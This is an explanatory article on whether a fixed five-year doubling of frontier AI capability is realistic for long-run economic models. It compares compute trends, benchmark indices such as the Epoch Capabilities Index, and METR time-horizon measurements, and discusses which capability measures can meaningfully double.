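# Is a five-year doubling of frontier AI capability a realistic fixed growth rate for long-run models?

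## What a five-year doubling means and where such a rate is used

A frontier model is an AI model among the most capable in existence at a given date. Economists and policy researchers who study what AI will do over decades, to wages for instance, or to countries that trail the leading developers, need some assumption about how fast frontier models improve. Many of them make no attempt to explain that improvement. They write down a constant growth rate and get on with the question they care about. (The word "model" is unlucky here, since it covers both the AI system and the researcher's equations. A "long-run model" is always the equations.)

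One candidate for the rate is a doubling of frontier capability every five years. That is very fast compared with ordinary economic growth but slow compared with recent AI progress, and extremely slow in some units. Whether the rate is realistic therefore depends heavily on what exactly doubles.

### The arithmetic

Let F(t) be frontier capability t years from now and F₀ its level today. The assumption is

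$$F(t) = F_0\,e^{gt}, \qquad g = \frac{\ln 2}{5} \approx 0.139.$$

The frontier growth rate g is a continuous rate of 13.9% a year, which compounds to 14.9% over a full year. The two figures are easy to confuse when comparing one researcher's rate with another's. The starting level F₀ only sets the units, so a modeller can set it to 1 and measure capability as a multiple of today's frontier. Capability is then 2 after five years, 4 after ten, 16 after twenty and 64 after thirty. A tenfold gain takes about 16.6 years.

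| Doubling time | g | Growth per year | After 5 years | After 10 | After 20 | After 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.069 | 7.2% | 1.4× | 2× | 4× | 8× |
| 5 years | 0.139 | 14.9% | 2× | 4× | 16× | 64× |
| 2 years | 0.347 | 41.4% | 5.7× | 32× | 1,024× | about 33,000× |
| 6 months | 1.386 | 300% | 1,024× | about 1 million× | about 10¹²× | about 10¹⁸× |

The rate in the bottom row is close to a published estimate. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) puts the doubling time of the computation behind frontier models at five to six months over 2010–2024. Doubling every six months for thirty years would give a factor of about 10¹⁸, which is implausible for something that runs on chips and electricity. This is the main reason long-run modellers don't simply extend the recent rate that far. It doesn't follow that five years is the right replacement, because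 a few more years of very fast growth followed by a slowdown would also avoid the implausible factor, and would lead to a quite different level of capability in year ten.

### What goes into a frontier model

Developers produce a frontier model through a training run, a long computation in which thousands of chips adjust the model's parameters to fit data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in that run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Developers also find better algorithms, so the same number of operations produces a better model. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms.

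*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) reports that training compute was growing about fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency about 2.5-fold, so effective compute grew about tenfold. (The factors multiply, so the continuous rates add: 1.39 plus 0.92 is about 2.30.) Korinek also divides the growth in training compute, which is sixteenfold over two years, between better chips and higher spending. Moore's law, the long-standing pattern of chip efficiency doubling about every two years, accounts for a factor of two. The remaining factor of eight came from spending, which almost tripled every year and so accounted for most of the growth in training compute.

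These quantities are inputs to capability, not measures of it, and Korinek is explicit that what matters economically is how inputs turn into things AI systems can do. Scaling laws are fitted curves that relate a model's size and training data to its prediction error, but prediction error does not directly measure useful work. The meaning of a five-year doubling therefore depends on what is doubling. If effective compute took five years to double, after growing tenfold in one, the field would have come close to a standstill, but if the value of what AI produces on a given task doubled every five years, the economic effect could be large.

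Money also explains why so few firms train frontier models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), an analysis of whether states can build their own frontier AI, uses a cluster of 100,000 GPUs (the specialised chips used for AI) as its working unit of frontier compute in 2026. Such a cluster requires three to five billion dollars of capital and draws roughly 130 to 180 megawatts from the grid. The paper projects that single training runs will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. Some of its cost estimates come from a consultancy and are better read as orders of magnitude, but costs on this scale still exclude nearly everybody.

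Followers are the developers, countries and open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) behind the frontier. The cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly, and *Sovereign by necessity?* concludes that a determined state can always build last year's model. But a follower's efforts have little effect on how fast the frontier advances, so taking that speed as given is about as natural as it can be in a long-run model of followers.

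### Why fix a rate at all

Economists call a quantity exogenous when the modeller sets it and nothing in the model can change it. One example is labour in the standard account of an industrial economy, where output depends on technology, capital and labour. Korinek notes that the workforce grows so slowly that economists usually treat it as exogenous. Wages in such a model can double without adding a worker. An endogenous quantity is one that the model determines. In *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, investment is endogenous because it responds to AI progress.

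Models often take the growth of the frontier as given because they are built to study something else. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) examines what happens to wages and growth once computers can do all economically valuable work. It takes the path of computing resources as given, and its results require only that computing eventually becomes large enough. Labour's share of income goes to zero in the limit whether compute doubles every five years or every six months. The doubling rate still matters for growth, because output in that limit grows at the same rate as compute. A five-year doubling of compute is therefore far from a moderate assumption, since it would mean an economy growing by 14.9% a year.

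*Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) needs no growth rate at all. It studies how much a firm should invest in the skills of workers who must step in when an AI system fails. The path of AI is exogenous and known to everyone in the model, and the two-period version requires only that the technology not get worse from one period to the next. Any result that relies on this assumption alone holds whether capability doubles every five years or every two.

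Constant exponential growth also keeps the mathematics tractable. Ratios settle down, dates have formulas, and a reader can check the answer by hand.

The shortage of data is another reason to use a simple fixed rate. Data are limited even for training compute, which is much easier to measure than capability. In *Training compute of frontier AI models*, the research group Epoch AI left two game-playing systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, out of its fit as atypical. With them included, the best fit becomes a line with a break in 2018 and growth of 3.3-fold a year after it. When two systems can change the trend that much, a growth process with several parameters would add little, and a single round number is at least clearly an assumption.

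*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) is a decent example of how to handle a growth rate after choosing it. It forecasts how many AI models will cross the training-compute thresholds that regulators use, which requires a growth rate for compute. The historical rate was 6.3-fold a year, and an outside forecast gave 3.4-fold. The baseline puts a weight of one quarter on the historical rate and three quarters on the forecast. The paper describes this as a subjective choice and reruns everything with other weights in an appendix. More weight on the historical rate raises the median counts.

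### How published models set the rate

Some modellers fix the growth of compute and derive capability from it. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, studies how much faster competing labs develop than they would under a common rule. Installed compute K doubles every six months, by assumption. Capability F is an index that runs from 0, where AI systems automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, where they surpass human scientists in every field. It moves according to

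$$\dot F = \phi(F)\,(xK)^{\varepsilon}, \qquad \varepsilon = \tfrac12,$$

where x is the share of compute that a lab puts into capability research and φ(F) is the productivity of that research. With ε at one half, quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace. But φ rises tenfold between the two ends of the index, because better AI speeds up AI research.

Steady growth in the inputs therefore produces accelerating growth in capability. At full speed, the index takes 18 months to rise from 0 to 1, with about 15 months to reach 0.5 and about 3 to cover the rest. Capability is partly endogenous here, although compute is not, so a lab that halves its research share takes 22.1 months to reach 1 instead of 18.

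In Gan's equations, the passage takes about 29 months if compute doubles every five years, a tenth of the assumed growth rate, and everything else stays the same. The delay is surprisingly mild because the horizon is short and the feedback in φ drives much of the change however fast compute grows. A growth rate that suits one variable may not suit another. In this model, a five-year doubling is a good assumption for K but meaningless for F, because F starts at zero and stops at one.

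*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper about who should pay for safety research, labels its compute path, with a six-month doubling time, illustrative. Gan anchors the path to the compute spending of one developer, Anthropic, which doubled about every six months from mid-2025 to mid-2026, but he calls that a fast case. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), on verified restraint between countries, uses the same doubling time. The three papers share one calibration, so they aren't independent evidence for it.

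Other modellers specify the level of AI directly instead of deriving it from compute. In *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, Chen (2026) has AI capability grow exponentially from an initial level at a constant rate, the same form as F(t). Capability here is the output of AI on a task it performs, so doubling it means twice the output on that task. Chen derives a threshold for the growth rate. Below it, labour's share of income can fall but settles at a positive level. Above it, falling wages cut demand, firms under pressure automate more, and labour's share reaches zero in finite time unless policy intervenes. The choice of rate therefore nearly determines the conclusion. Chen rightly calls the exercise a stress test, not a forecast, and models adoption by firms separately, so fast capability growth need not mean equally fast automation.

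The closest published assumption to a five-year doubling is in Zhang and Zhang (2026), *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, a preprint on competition between AI developers. In its twenty-year simulation, the "Global Technological Frontier" grows exogenously at g = 0.10, doubling in just under seven years. Each firm's productivity depends on that frontier and on the firm's own research. The frontier ends at 7.4 times its starting level, compared with 16 times under a five-year doubling.

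The stated basis for the growth rate of 0.10 is "Annualized Moore's Law & Algorithmic gains", but the figure can't follow directly from these, because a two-year doubling from Moore's law alone gives 0.347 a year before any algorithmic gain. Zhang and Zhang define the growing quantity as the theoretical maximum efficiency of current algorithms and hardware, which is not quite the capability of the best model. They give the capability of each firm's model a separate variable.

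Still, Zhang and Zhang's paper shows how such a rate affects a model's results. In their model, a developer that stops investing loses 8% of its economic value a year to ordinary depreciation, plus 1.5 times the frontier growth rate, g. The total loss is 23% at g = 0.10 and would be 29% at g = 0.139, the rate for a five-year doubling. Neither percentage is very reliable, because the paper elsewhere gives the coefficient as 2.8 instead of 1.5. In the part of the model about firms that build applications on AI models, they vary g from 0 to 0.20, a range that includes the five-year doubling.

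A model can also leave time out. Nayebi (2025), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, asks how productive AI would have to become on automatable tasks, relative to automation before AI, to fund a public transfer worth 11% of US GDP. The central estimate is about 5.6 times, or 3.2 times if the public captured a third of AI income instead of roughly 15%. Nayebi says this is not a forecast of dates. Getting a date from it requires assuming a growth rate, which then determines the date. Starting from 1, productivity would reach 5.6 in a little over twelve years if it doubled every five years, or in about fifteen months if it doubled every six months.

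A compromise is to set a baseline growth rate but let growth slow over time. In Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model*, algorithmic efficiency grows at a set baseline rate towards a maximum, and growth fades to zero as efficiency approaches it. The modeller must also choose that maximum. Epoch AI took its default range for the maximum from an internal poll, so the model still relies on guesswork.

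None of these models uses a five-year doubling. The rate is best treated as a stated assumption with no pedigree, which is no disgrace given where the other numbers come from, but it does mean that the case for it has to be made from scratch. Someone judging it has five things to settle:

- What is doubling, and does "twice as much" mean anything in that unit?
- How does the rate compare with the measured record of that same quantity?
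- Could the money, chips, power and research behind it keep growing for the whole horizon?
- Would anything inside the long-run model speed up or slow down the frontier, if the modeller let it?
- How far do the results move when the rate does? In a worked example from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), AI systems that can handle 39-minute tasks, with a doubling time of 218 days, reach month-long tasks in about 4.8 years. Halving the starting level adds 0.6 years to that. Doubling the doubling time adds another 4.8.

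## Choosing a measure of capability that can meaningfully double

Doubling is only meaningful on a scale with a true zero. A day at 20°C isn't twice as hot as a day at 10°C, because the Celsius zero is the freezing point of water, chosen for convenience. On the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, the same change is from 283 to 293, a rise of 3.5%. Celsius is an interval scale, on which differences are meaningful but ratios aren't, whereas Kelvin is a ratio scale, as are the scales for length, money and FLOP.

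The growth rate of a quantity F is its yearly change divided by its value, F′/F. Changing the unit multiplies F by a constant, which cancels, so the rate stays the same. But moving the zero by b changes the rate to F′/(F + b), and a suitable b will produce almost any rate. On an interval scale, where the zero is arbitrary, a five-year doubling therefore depends mostly on where the modeller puts the zero.

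Some measures are weaker still and only rank models. Applying any increasing function to such a score preserves the ranking. Taking the exponential, for example, would turn linear growth into exponential growth without any change in the data.

### Benchmark percentages

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and a model's score is the share it gets right. A model that scores 40% doesn't necessarily have twice the ability of one that scores 20%, because a score of zero doesn't mean zero ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that OpenAI's first GPT model and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is substantially more capable.

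Growth in a multiple-choice score depends on whether the score is counted from zero or from the level expected by guessing, and the choice is open to argument. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, traces the history of MMLU, a general-knowledge test on which guessing earns 25%. GPT-2 scored 32.4% and GPT-3 scored 43.9%, a rise of 35% when counted from zero. Counted from the guessing level, the scores are 7.4 and 18.9 points, which makes GPT-3's score about 2.6 times GPT-2's.

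MMLU scores also have a ceiling. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, which limits legitimate scores to about 93%, so GPT-4's score of 86.4% could not double. A projection that started from GPT-3's score and doubled every five years would reach the ceiling in under five and a half years, regardless of actual progress in AI. Switching to a harder benchmark only postpones the problem. On Humanity's Last Exam, a newer test, the best score rose from 13.4% in early 2025 to 44.7% by April 2026, while MMLU scores had almost no room to rise.

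### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to get round the ceiling. It combines 41 benchmarks, by the count in Epoch AI's *Overview*, into one number per model. The statistics come from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model m on benchmark b as

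$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}},$$

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and the slope α sets how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores on record. Because many models have taken overlapping sets of benchmarks, a model from 2023 and one from 2026 can sit on the same scale without sharing a single test.

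The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty. If Epoch AI added 1,000 to every capability and every difficulty, the predicted scores would stay the same, so data can't determine where zero is. Data can't determine the size of a point either, because stretching the scale and shrinking the slopes to match also leaves the predictions unchanged. Researchers therefore have to choose both. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a commonsense test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65, a rise of 46%. The published index fixes the same two models at 130 and 150, a rise of 15%.

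GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, scores 167 on the index. Its lead over GPT-5 depends on the zero in the same way:

| Points taken off the scale | GPT-5 | GPT-6 Astra | Rise | Published ECI if Astra's score doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 167 | 11% | 334 |
| 100 | 50 | 67 | 34% | 234 |
| 125 | 25 | 42 | 68% | 209 |

Epoch AI's *FAQ* calls the ECI's absolute values "meaningless by themselves". Applying a five-year doubling to the ECI could produce a 2031 forecast of 334, 234 or 209 from the same data and the same rate. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, the measure of task length described below. By that rule, the highest and lowest forecasts are 25 doublings apart.

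A straight line, in points per year, can describe growth in the ECI, and the slopes of such lines can be compared. Epoch AI finds that the frontier advanced by 14 points a year with reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before they answer) and by 6 points a year without them. This comparison holds wherever the scale's zero is set.

Even the equal spacing of points depends on an assumption. Epoch AI says that a jump from 100 to 110 should, in theory, be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This is because it uses a logistic curve, which treats a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark as about equal to one from 88% to 95%. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which fitted the scores just as well. On that line, the first gain is more than three times the second. Switching from the curve to the line probably wouldn't change the broad trend, but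 the exact spacing of models depends partly on which one the modeller chooses.

### Reading points as odds

One genuine ratio does come out of the ECI. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the formula above rearranges to

$$\text{odds} = \frac{\text{score}}{1 - \text{score}} = e^{\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}.$$

A model's odds of success have a true zero, where the model never succeeds, and no upper limit. A gain of x points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) multiplies these odds by e^(αx) from any starting level, where α is the benchmark's slope. The ECI uses average scores for whole benchmarks, so these are the odds of success on a question drawn at random from a benchmark. Epoch AI publishes slopes for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, which both have a difficulty of 145.4.

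| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Expected score at ECI 167 | 85% | 99% |
| Increase in the odds | 3.9× | 36× |
| Points that double the odds | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| Points a year for a five-year doubling | 1.7 | 0.7 |

The step from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra multiplies the odds by about 4 on one benchmark and about 36 on the other. Both figures are correct for their benchmarks, but there is no figure for capability in general. The larger figure is also less reliable because it depends on a score of 99%, and Epoch AI notes that near 0% and 100%, a wide range of ECI values gives almost the same score.

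Odds aren't obviously the right measure for an economist, either. They double when a model's accuracy rises from 50% to 67%, and also when it rises from 98% to 99%. A customer who checks every answer would pay more for the first improvement, but one who can't check might well prefer the second because it halves the errors.

### Why general capability has no natural unit

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't capture what a model can do. Their formula predicts scores on most benchmarks fairly well, but Claude models score higher than it predicts on a coding benchmark and lower on GeoBench, which tests image understanding. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaces the single axis with four. Models have passed every human group in the comparison on scientific knowledge and reasoning, but human experts still lead on fluid intelligence.

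If skills improve at different speeds, the growth of "general capability" is an average weighted by the choice of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues concede that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight, even though the questions hadn't changed. Computing the index separately for each field doesn't show which is improving faster because, according to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the mathematics and software versions are rescaled to rise at the same pace as the general index.

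Temperature got its absolute zero from a physical theory that explained why different thermometers roughly agree. No comparable theory connects the measures of AI capability. Ho and colleagues find a close statistical link between their capability score and the logarithm of the time horizon, so the same progress is a straight line on their score and an exponential on the time horizon. There is no basis in the data for treating either as the true picture.

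### How the time horizon works

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures them in human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, define the 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with 50% success. METR records how long skilled people take on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and lets each model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of task length, which can be written as

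$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. This is nearly the ECI formula, with ln h as capability and ln t as difficulty. The important change is that METR measures difficulty with a clock, and clocks have a zero.

The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. Setting P to 0.8 gives t = h × (1/4)^(1/β), so if β were 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of 3 hours and a 99% horizon of about seven minutes. If β is the same for every model, the choice of success rate affects the length of the horizon but not its growth rate. If newer models have steeper or flatter curves, the growth rate also depends on the success rate chosen.

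The time horizon passes the formal test that the ECI fails, because two hours is twice as long as one hour. But a model with twice the horizon is not necessarily twice as capable. By Lee's figures, GPT-2 could handle tasks of about two seconds and GPT-5 tasks of about three hours, a factor of 5,400, yet few people would say GPT-5 is 5,400 times as capable. The horizon measures the amount of serial human labour that an AI system can replace, and METR (2026) warns against reading it as the time the system can work alone.

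### Objections to the time horizon

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects to almost every part of METR's procedure. The tasks are artificial because software scores them, nothing in the environment changes unless the model changes it, and single mistakes rarely do much damage. On the messier half of the tasks in the original study, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time. The human sample is also small. METR used 286 successful human attempts, about three per task, for the 97 tasks that make up most of the range above one minute. It recruited people mainly through its employees' professional contacts and paid them by the hour, which rewards slow work, though Witkin reports that it also paid bonuses for speed.

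Some of these objections matter much more than others for choosing a growth rate. If METR's engineers took 50% longer than typical programmers on every task, every horizon would be 50% too long, but the doubling time would still be right. An error that varies with task length would distort the growth rate. For example, if hourly pay inflated the measured times of long tasks proportionally more than those of short ones, so that true length grew only as the 0.8 power of measured length, the true growth rate would be a fifth lower than the measured one. The effect of using unrealistic tasks is harder to assess. The growth rate would be unaffected if the messiness of real work shortened every model's horizon by the same proportion, but nobody has shown that it does.

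The shortage of long tasks directly affects the growth rate. *How to game the METR plot* observes that frontier models spent 2025 moving through horizons of one to four hours, where the original set had just 14 tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set, raising the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It also changed or dropped tasks with confusing instructions or faulty scoring, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. A few weeks later, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the larger set as nearly saturated.

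Once a model solves most of the longest tasks, the upper end of its time horizon becomes very uncertain. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, a range of almost four doublings. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task might have changed the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. In March 2026 METR also corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less, so it lowered the measured growth rate as well as the horizons themselves.

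### From hours to months

Going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks is a doubling, and so is going from one-month to two-month tasks, but the gains in ability needn't be equal. METR's tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to check. Lee argues that the longer real work lasts, the less it resembles these tasks, since it involves other people, its goals shift, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a post about METR's benchmark, says that most tasks that take people 16 hours or more aren't fully self-contained.

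Suppose a model makes fatal mistakes at a constant rate per hour of work. Every doubling of the horizon then requires the same improvement, which is to halve that rate. Going from one hour to two means cutting it from 0.69 to 0.35 per hour, and going from one working month (160 hours) to two means cutting it from 0.0043 to 0.0022. But if a month-long project also depends on remembering why the team rejected a design in the first week, making fewer mistakes per hour won't be enough. And if a manager can split the project into 160 separate one-hour pieces, a model with a one-hour horizon may already be able to do most of it.

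The economic value of a doubling also depends on how much work is in the tasks it newly covers. Let G(h) be the share of paid work in tasks no longer than h. Doubling the horizon adds G(2h) − G(h) to the share covered, and since G can't exceed 1, these additions must eventually shrink. Even if the horizon keeps doubling forever, the total gain from covering more work is therefore limited. Better evidence on long tasks will be slow to arrive because METR pays at least $50 an hour, so by Lee's arithmetic one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000.

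### Training loss

Training loss, L, measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each word or word fragment that actually came next. A modeller might use 1/L, which rises as predictions improve, as a measure of capability.

A loss of zero would mean perfect prediction, but no model can reach it because text is partly unpredictable. If the loss L is 2.0 and the unpredictable part is 1.7, 1/L can rise by at most 18%, so it can never double. Counting only the avoidable part gives 1/(L − 1.7), which doubles when the loss falls to 1.85. But researchers have to estimate the unpredictable part, and if it were really 1.8, the same fall in loss would count as a fourfold gain. Losses are also comparable only on the same text, split into tokens the same way. Loss is useful for relating compute to capability, but not as the quantity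 that doubles in a long-run model.

### Time saved, output and revenue

Suppose a report takes an analyst ten hours, or five with an AI system. The time saved is 50%, which can double only if the report takes no time. Output per hour has doubled, and it doubles again if the report takes two and a half hours. In general, saving a share s of the time multiplies output per hour by 1/(1 − s). Output has a true zero and no upper limit, and doubling it has a clear meaning. Chen defines capability as the output of AI on a task it performs, which is a measure of this kind.

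The main weakness of measuring capability by output on tasks is that the result depends on which tasks are chosen. Output on a task can also grow much faster than output per worker. If an AI system helps with only half of a job's hours, even an infinitely fast one can at most double the worker's output. A model in which capability on the task keeps doubling for thirty years must therefore account for the rest of the job separately. Measured output per worker also depends on how quickly firms adopt AI and how well people use it, so it may be a poor guide to frontier capability in any given year.

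Revenue is easy to observe and has a true zero, but it is price times quantity. Competition can push prices down and shrink revenue while AI models improve, and a price rise can increase revenue when the AI model hasn't changed. A long-run model should also usually produce revenue as an output. A modeller who uses revenue growth as the measure of capability growth and then adds adoption separately counts adoption twice.

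### Matching the measure to the model

| Subject of the long-run model | Suitable measure | What a doubling asserts |
|---|---|---|
| Wages and economic growth | Output per hour on a fixed set of tasks | An AI system does twice as much of that work in an hour |
| Which tasks AI takes over, and when | Time horizon at a stated success rate | An AI system handles tasks twice as long |
| Chips, electricity and legal compute thresholds | Training compute | Developers use twice as many operations |
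| How far followers trail the frontier | ECI, in points | Nothing, so the modeller should use points per year |
| The value of AI firms | Revenue at constant prices | Customers spend twice as much |

A modeller also has to state how the chosen measure affects the outcome. If measured capability F grows at rate g and the outcome is proportional to F^η, the outcome grows at ηg, where η is the elasticity of the outcome with respect to capability. Suppose the time horizon doubles every six months and the value of AI's work doubles every five years. These rates are consistent if η is 0.1, which means handling tasks ten times as long makes an AI system's work worth about 26% more. People can reasonably disagree about whether 26% is too low.

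A modeller can state the measure, its growth rate and its effect on output in one sentence: "F is the output per hour of the best available AI system on a fixed list of software tasks, at 80% reliability, with October 2026 set to 1; F grows at 0.139 a year; output per worker in software rises by 0.5% for each 1% rise in F." A statement based on a time horizon also needs the version of METR's task set, since both the tasks and the estimates have changed. One based on revenue needs the year whose prices apply.

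## Comparing the assumed rate with measured progress

GPT-2 had a time horizon of two seconds in February 2019. If time horizons had doubled every five years from then, the best model of August 2025 would have managed tasks of about five seconds, but GPT-5 managed tasks of three hours. That is a difference of a factor of about 2,200, and none of the known faults in METR's method could plausibly produce an error that large. A five-year doubling is therefore plainly wrong as a description of how time horizons have grown so far. It fits some other measures better, and on at least one it looks too fast.

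### The growth of time horizons

Kwa and colleagues originally estimated a doubling every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. The trend already looked steeper towards the end of that period, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives four months as a possible doubling time for 2024. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, it estimated doubling times of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

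Both figures predate METR's correction of March 2026, but the correction makes little difference here. Its largest cut was 20%, about a third of one doubling, and the trend since 2024 covers about eight doublings. Even if the full cut fell at the end of the series, the doubling time would only rise from 89 days to about 93.

The choice of window matters more. *metr time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sums up the January release as tenfold growth a year, or a doubling every 110 days. A doubling every 89 days would mean seventeenfold growth a year. The post also predicts slower growth from 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizeable share of compute spending and developers can no longer scale it up so cheaply.

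No slowdown had appeared by November 2026, at least on the kind of tasks METR can score automatically. METR then published new measurements by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. That is close to the four months that Newsroom America gives for METR's earlier plot in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Both figures come from second-hand press accounts, so the decimal place in 3.6 deserves little weight.

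Over five years, the length of task a model can handle would grow by a factor of 2 with a five-year doubling, about 380 with a seven-month doubling, and about 33,000 with a four-month doubling. Starting from a 40-hour week, the best model of late 2031 would handle tasks of two weeks, nearly eight working years, or about 650 working years. The last figure is hard to interpret, since no single person has ever done such a task, and that is a good reason not to extend the recent trend very far. The two-week figure is also strange, because models would reach it in about four months at the current pace.

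ByteDance's research group Seed measured something rather different and got a similar rate. In *EdgeBench* (2026), it gave AI agents (systems that act over many steps with tools) at least twelve hours on each of 134 tasks and tracked how their scores rose as they worked. The average score follows

$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}},$$

where t is the time spent on the task, S_max is the highest score the agent can reach, t_mid is the time it needs to get halfway there, and β sets how sharply the score rises around that time. Across models released since September 2025, the speed at which agents learn from a task doubled about every three months. The tasks took human experts 57 hours on average, so this is a useful check on METR's much shorter ones. But the trend covers less than a year, and learning twice as fast isn't the same as being able to do twice as much.

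### What the ECI adds

The Epoch Capabilities Index has no doubling time, but it can show whether progress has been steady. Epoch AI's scores for the leading models have closely fitted a straight line since September 2024, when the pace rose to 14 points a year. The highest score rose from 136.6 with o1-mini to 150 with GPT-5 eleven months later, and then to 162.5 with Claude Fable 5 ten months after that. The rate was just under 15 points a year in both periods.

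OpenAI's own version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's internal index has sped up much more, rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

As a rule of thumb, a rise of five ECI points corresponds to one doubling of the time horizon. Fourteen points a year is therefore roughly 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months, which agrees well with the direct measurements. If the time horizon doubled every five years, the ECI would rise by roughly one point a year. Even models without reasoning, the slower of Epoch AI's two series, gained six points a year.

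That slower series also contains a warning about short windows. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023 and GPT-4o scored 128.8 in May 2024, a gain of 2.6 points in fourteen months. Someone who fitted a line to those two models would have concluded that the frontier was rising by about two points a year, and the rule of thumb would have turned that into a doubling every 2.2 years. Four months later the first reasoning models came out, and the pace rose several times over. (The scores are uncertain enough that the true gain might have been zero, or three times as large. That doesn't make the line any more useful.)

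Estimates of the horizon's doubling time have shifted in the same way. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 135 days for that year, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. Five months later, METR's new task set gave 89 days for 2024 and 2025 together. Some of the change came from newer models and some from newer tasks. Lee argues that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be a statistical artefact, because METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was so uncertain. Lee may be right, but all of these doubling times are less than an eighth of five years.

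### Whether the curve has to be exponential

A more fundamental objection is that the horizon isn't growing exponentially at all. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took METR's horizons for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and fitted an S-shaped curve:

$$h(d) = \gamma\,\sigma(\delta_1 d + \delta_2), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

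Here h is the 50% time horizon, d is the model's release date, γ is the ceiling, and the two δ parameters set the steepness and timing. The best fit put the inflection point, after which each month adds less than the one before, on 6 June 2025. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

The comparison of errors is much weaker than it looks. Ge and his co-authors chose their curve to minimise errors in the horizon itself, while METR chose its exponential to minimise errors in the horizon's logarithm, so the exponential is bound to do worse when judged on the horizon itself. That measure also makes the early models almost irrelevant, since missing GPT-5's horizon by 10% adds far more error than getting GPT-2's two-second horizon wrong by a factor of a hundred. Ge and his co-authors acknowledge that the two fits aren't directly comparable. They present their work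 as a demonstration that exponential forecasts are fragile and don't claim to offer a rigorous forecast of their own.

METR objects to fitting S-curves in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* because the left half of an S-curve looks just like an exponential. With data from only that half, tiny changes in the data can move the fitted ceiling enormously, so a modeller can't use the fit to predict where growth will stop until growth has visibly slowed.

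Later models have exceeded the ceiling this curve implies. An S-curve of this kind is at half its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the fitted inflection with a horizon of two to three hours, depending on the version of METR's tasks, so the ceiling can't be much above six hours. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had reached about sixteen hours, the limit of what METR could reliably measure.

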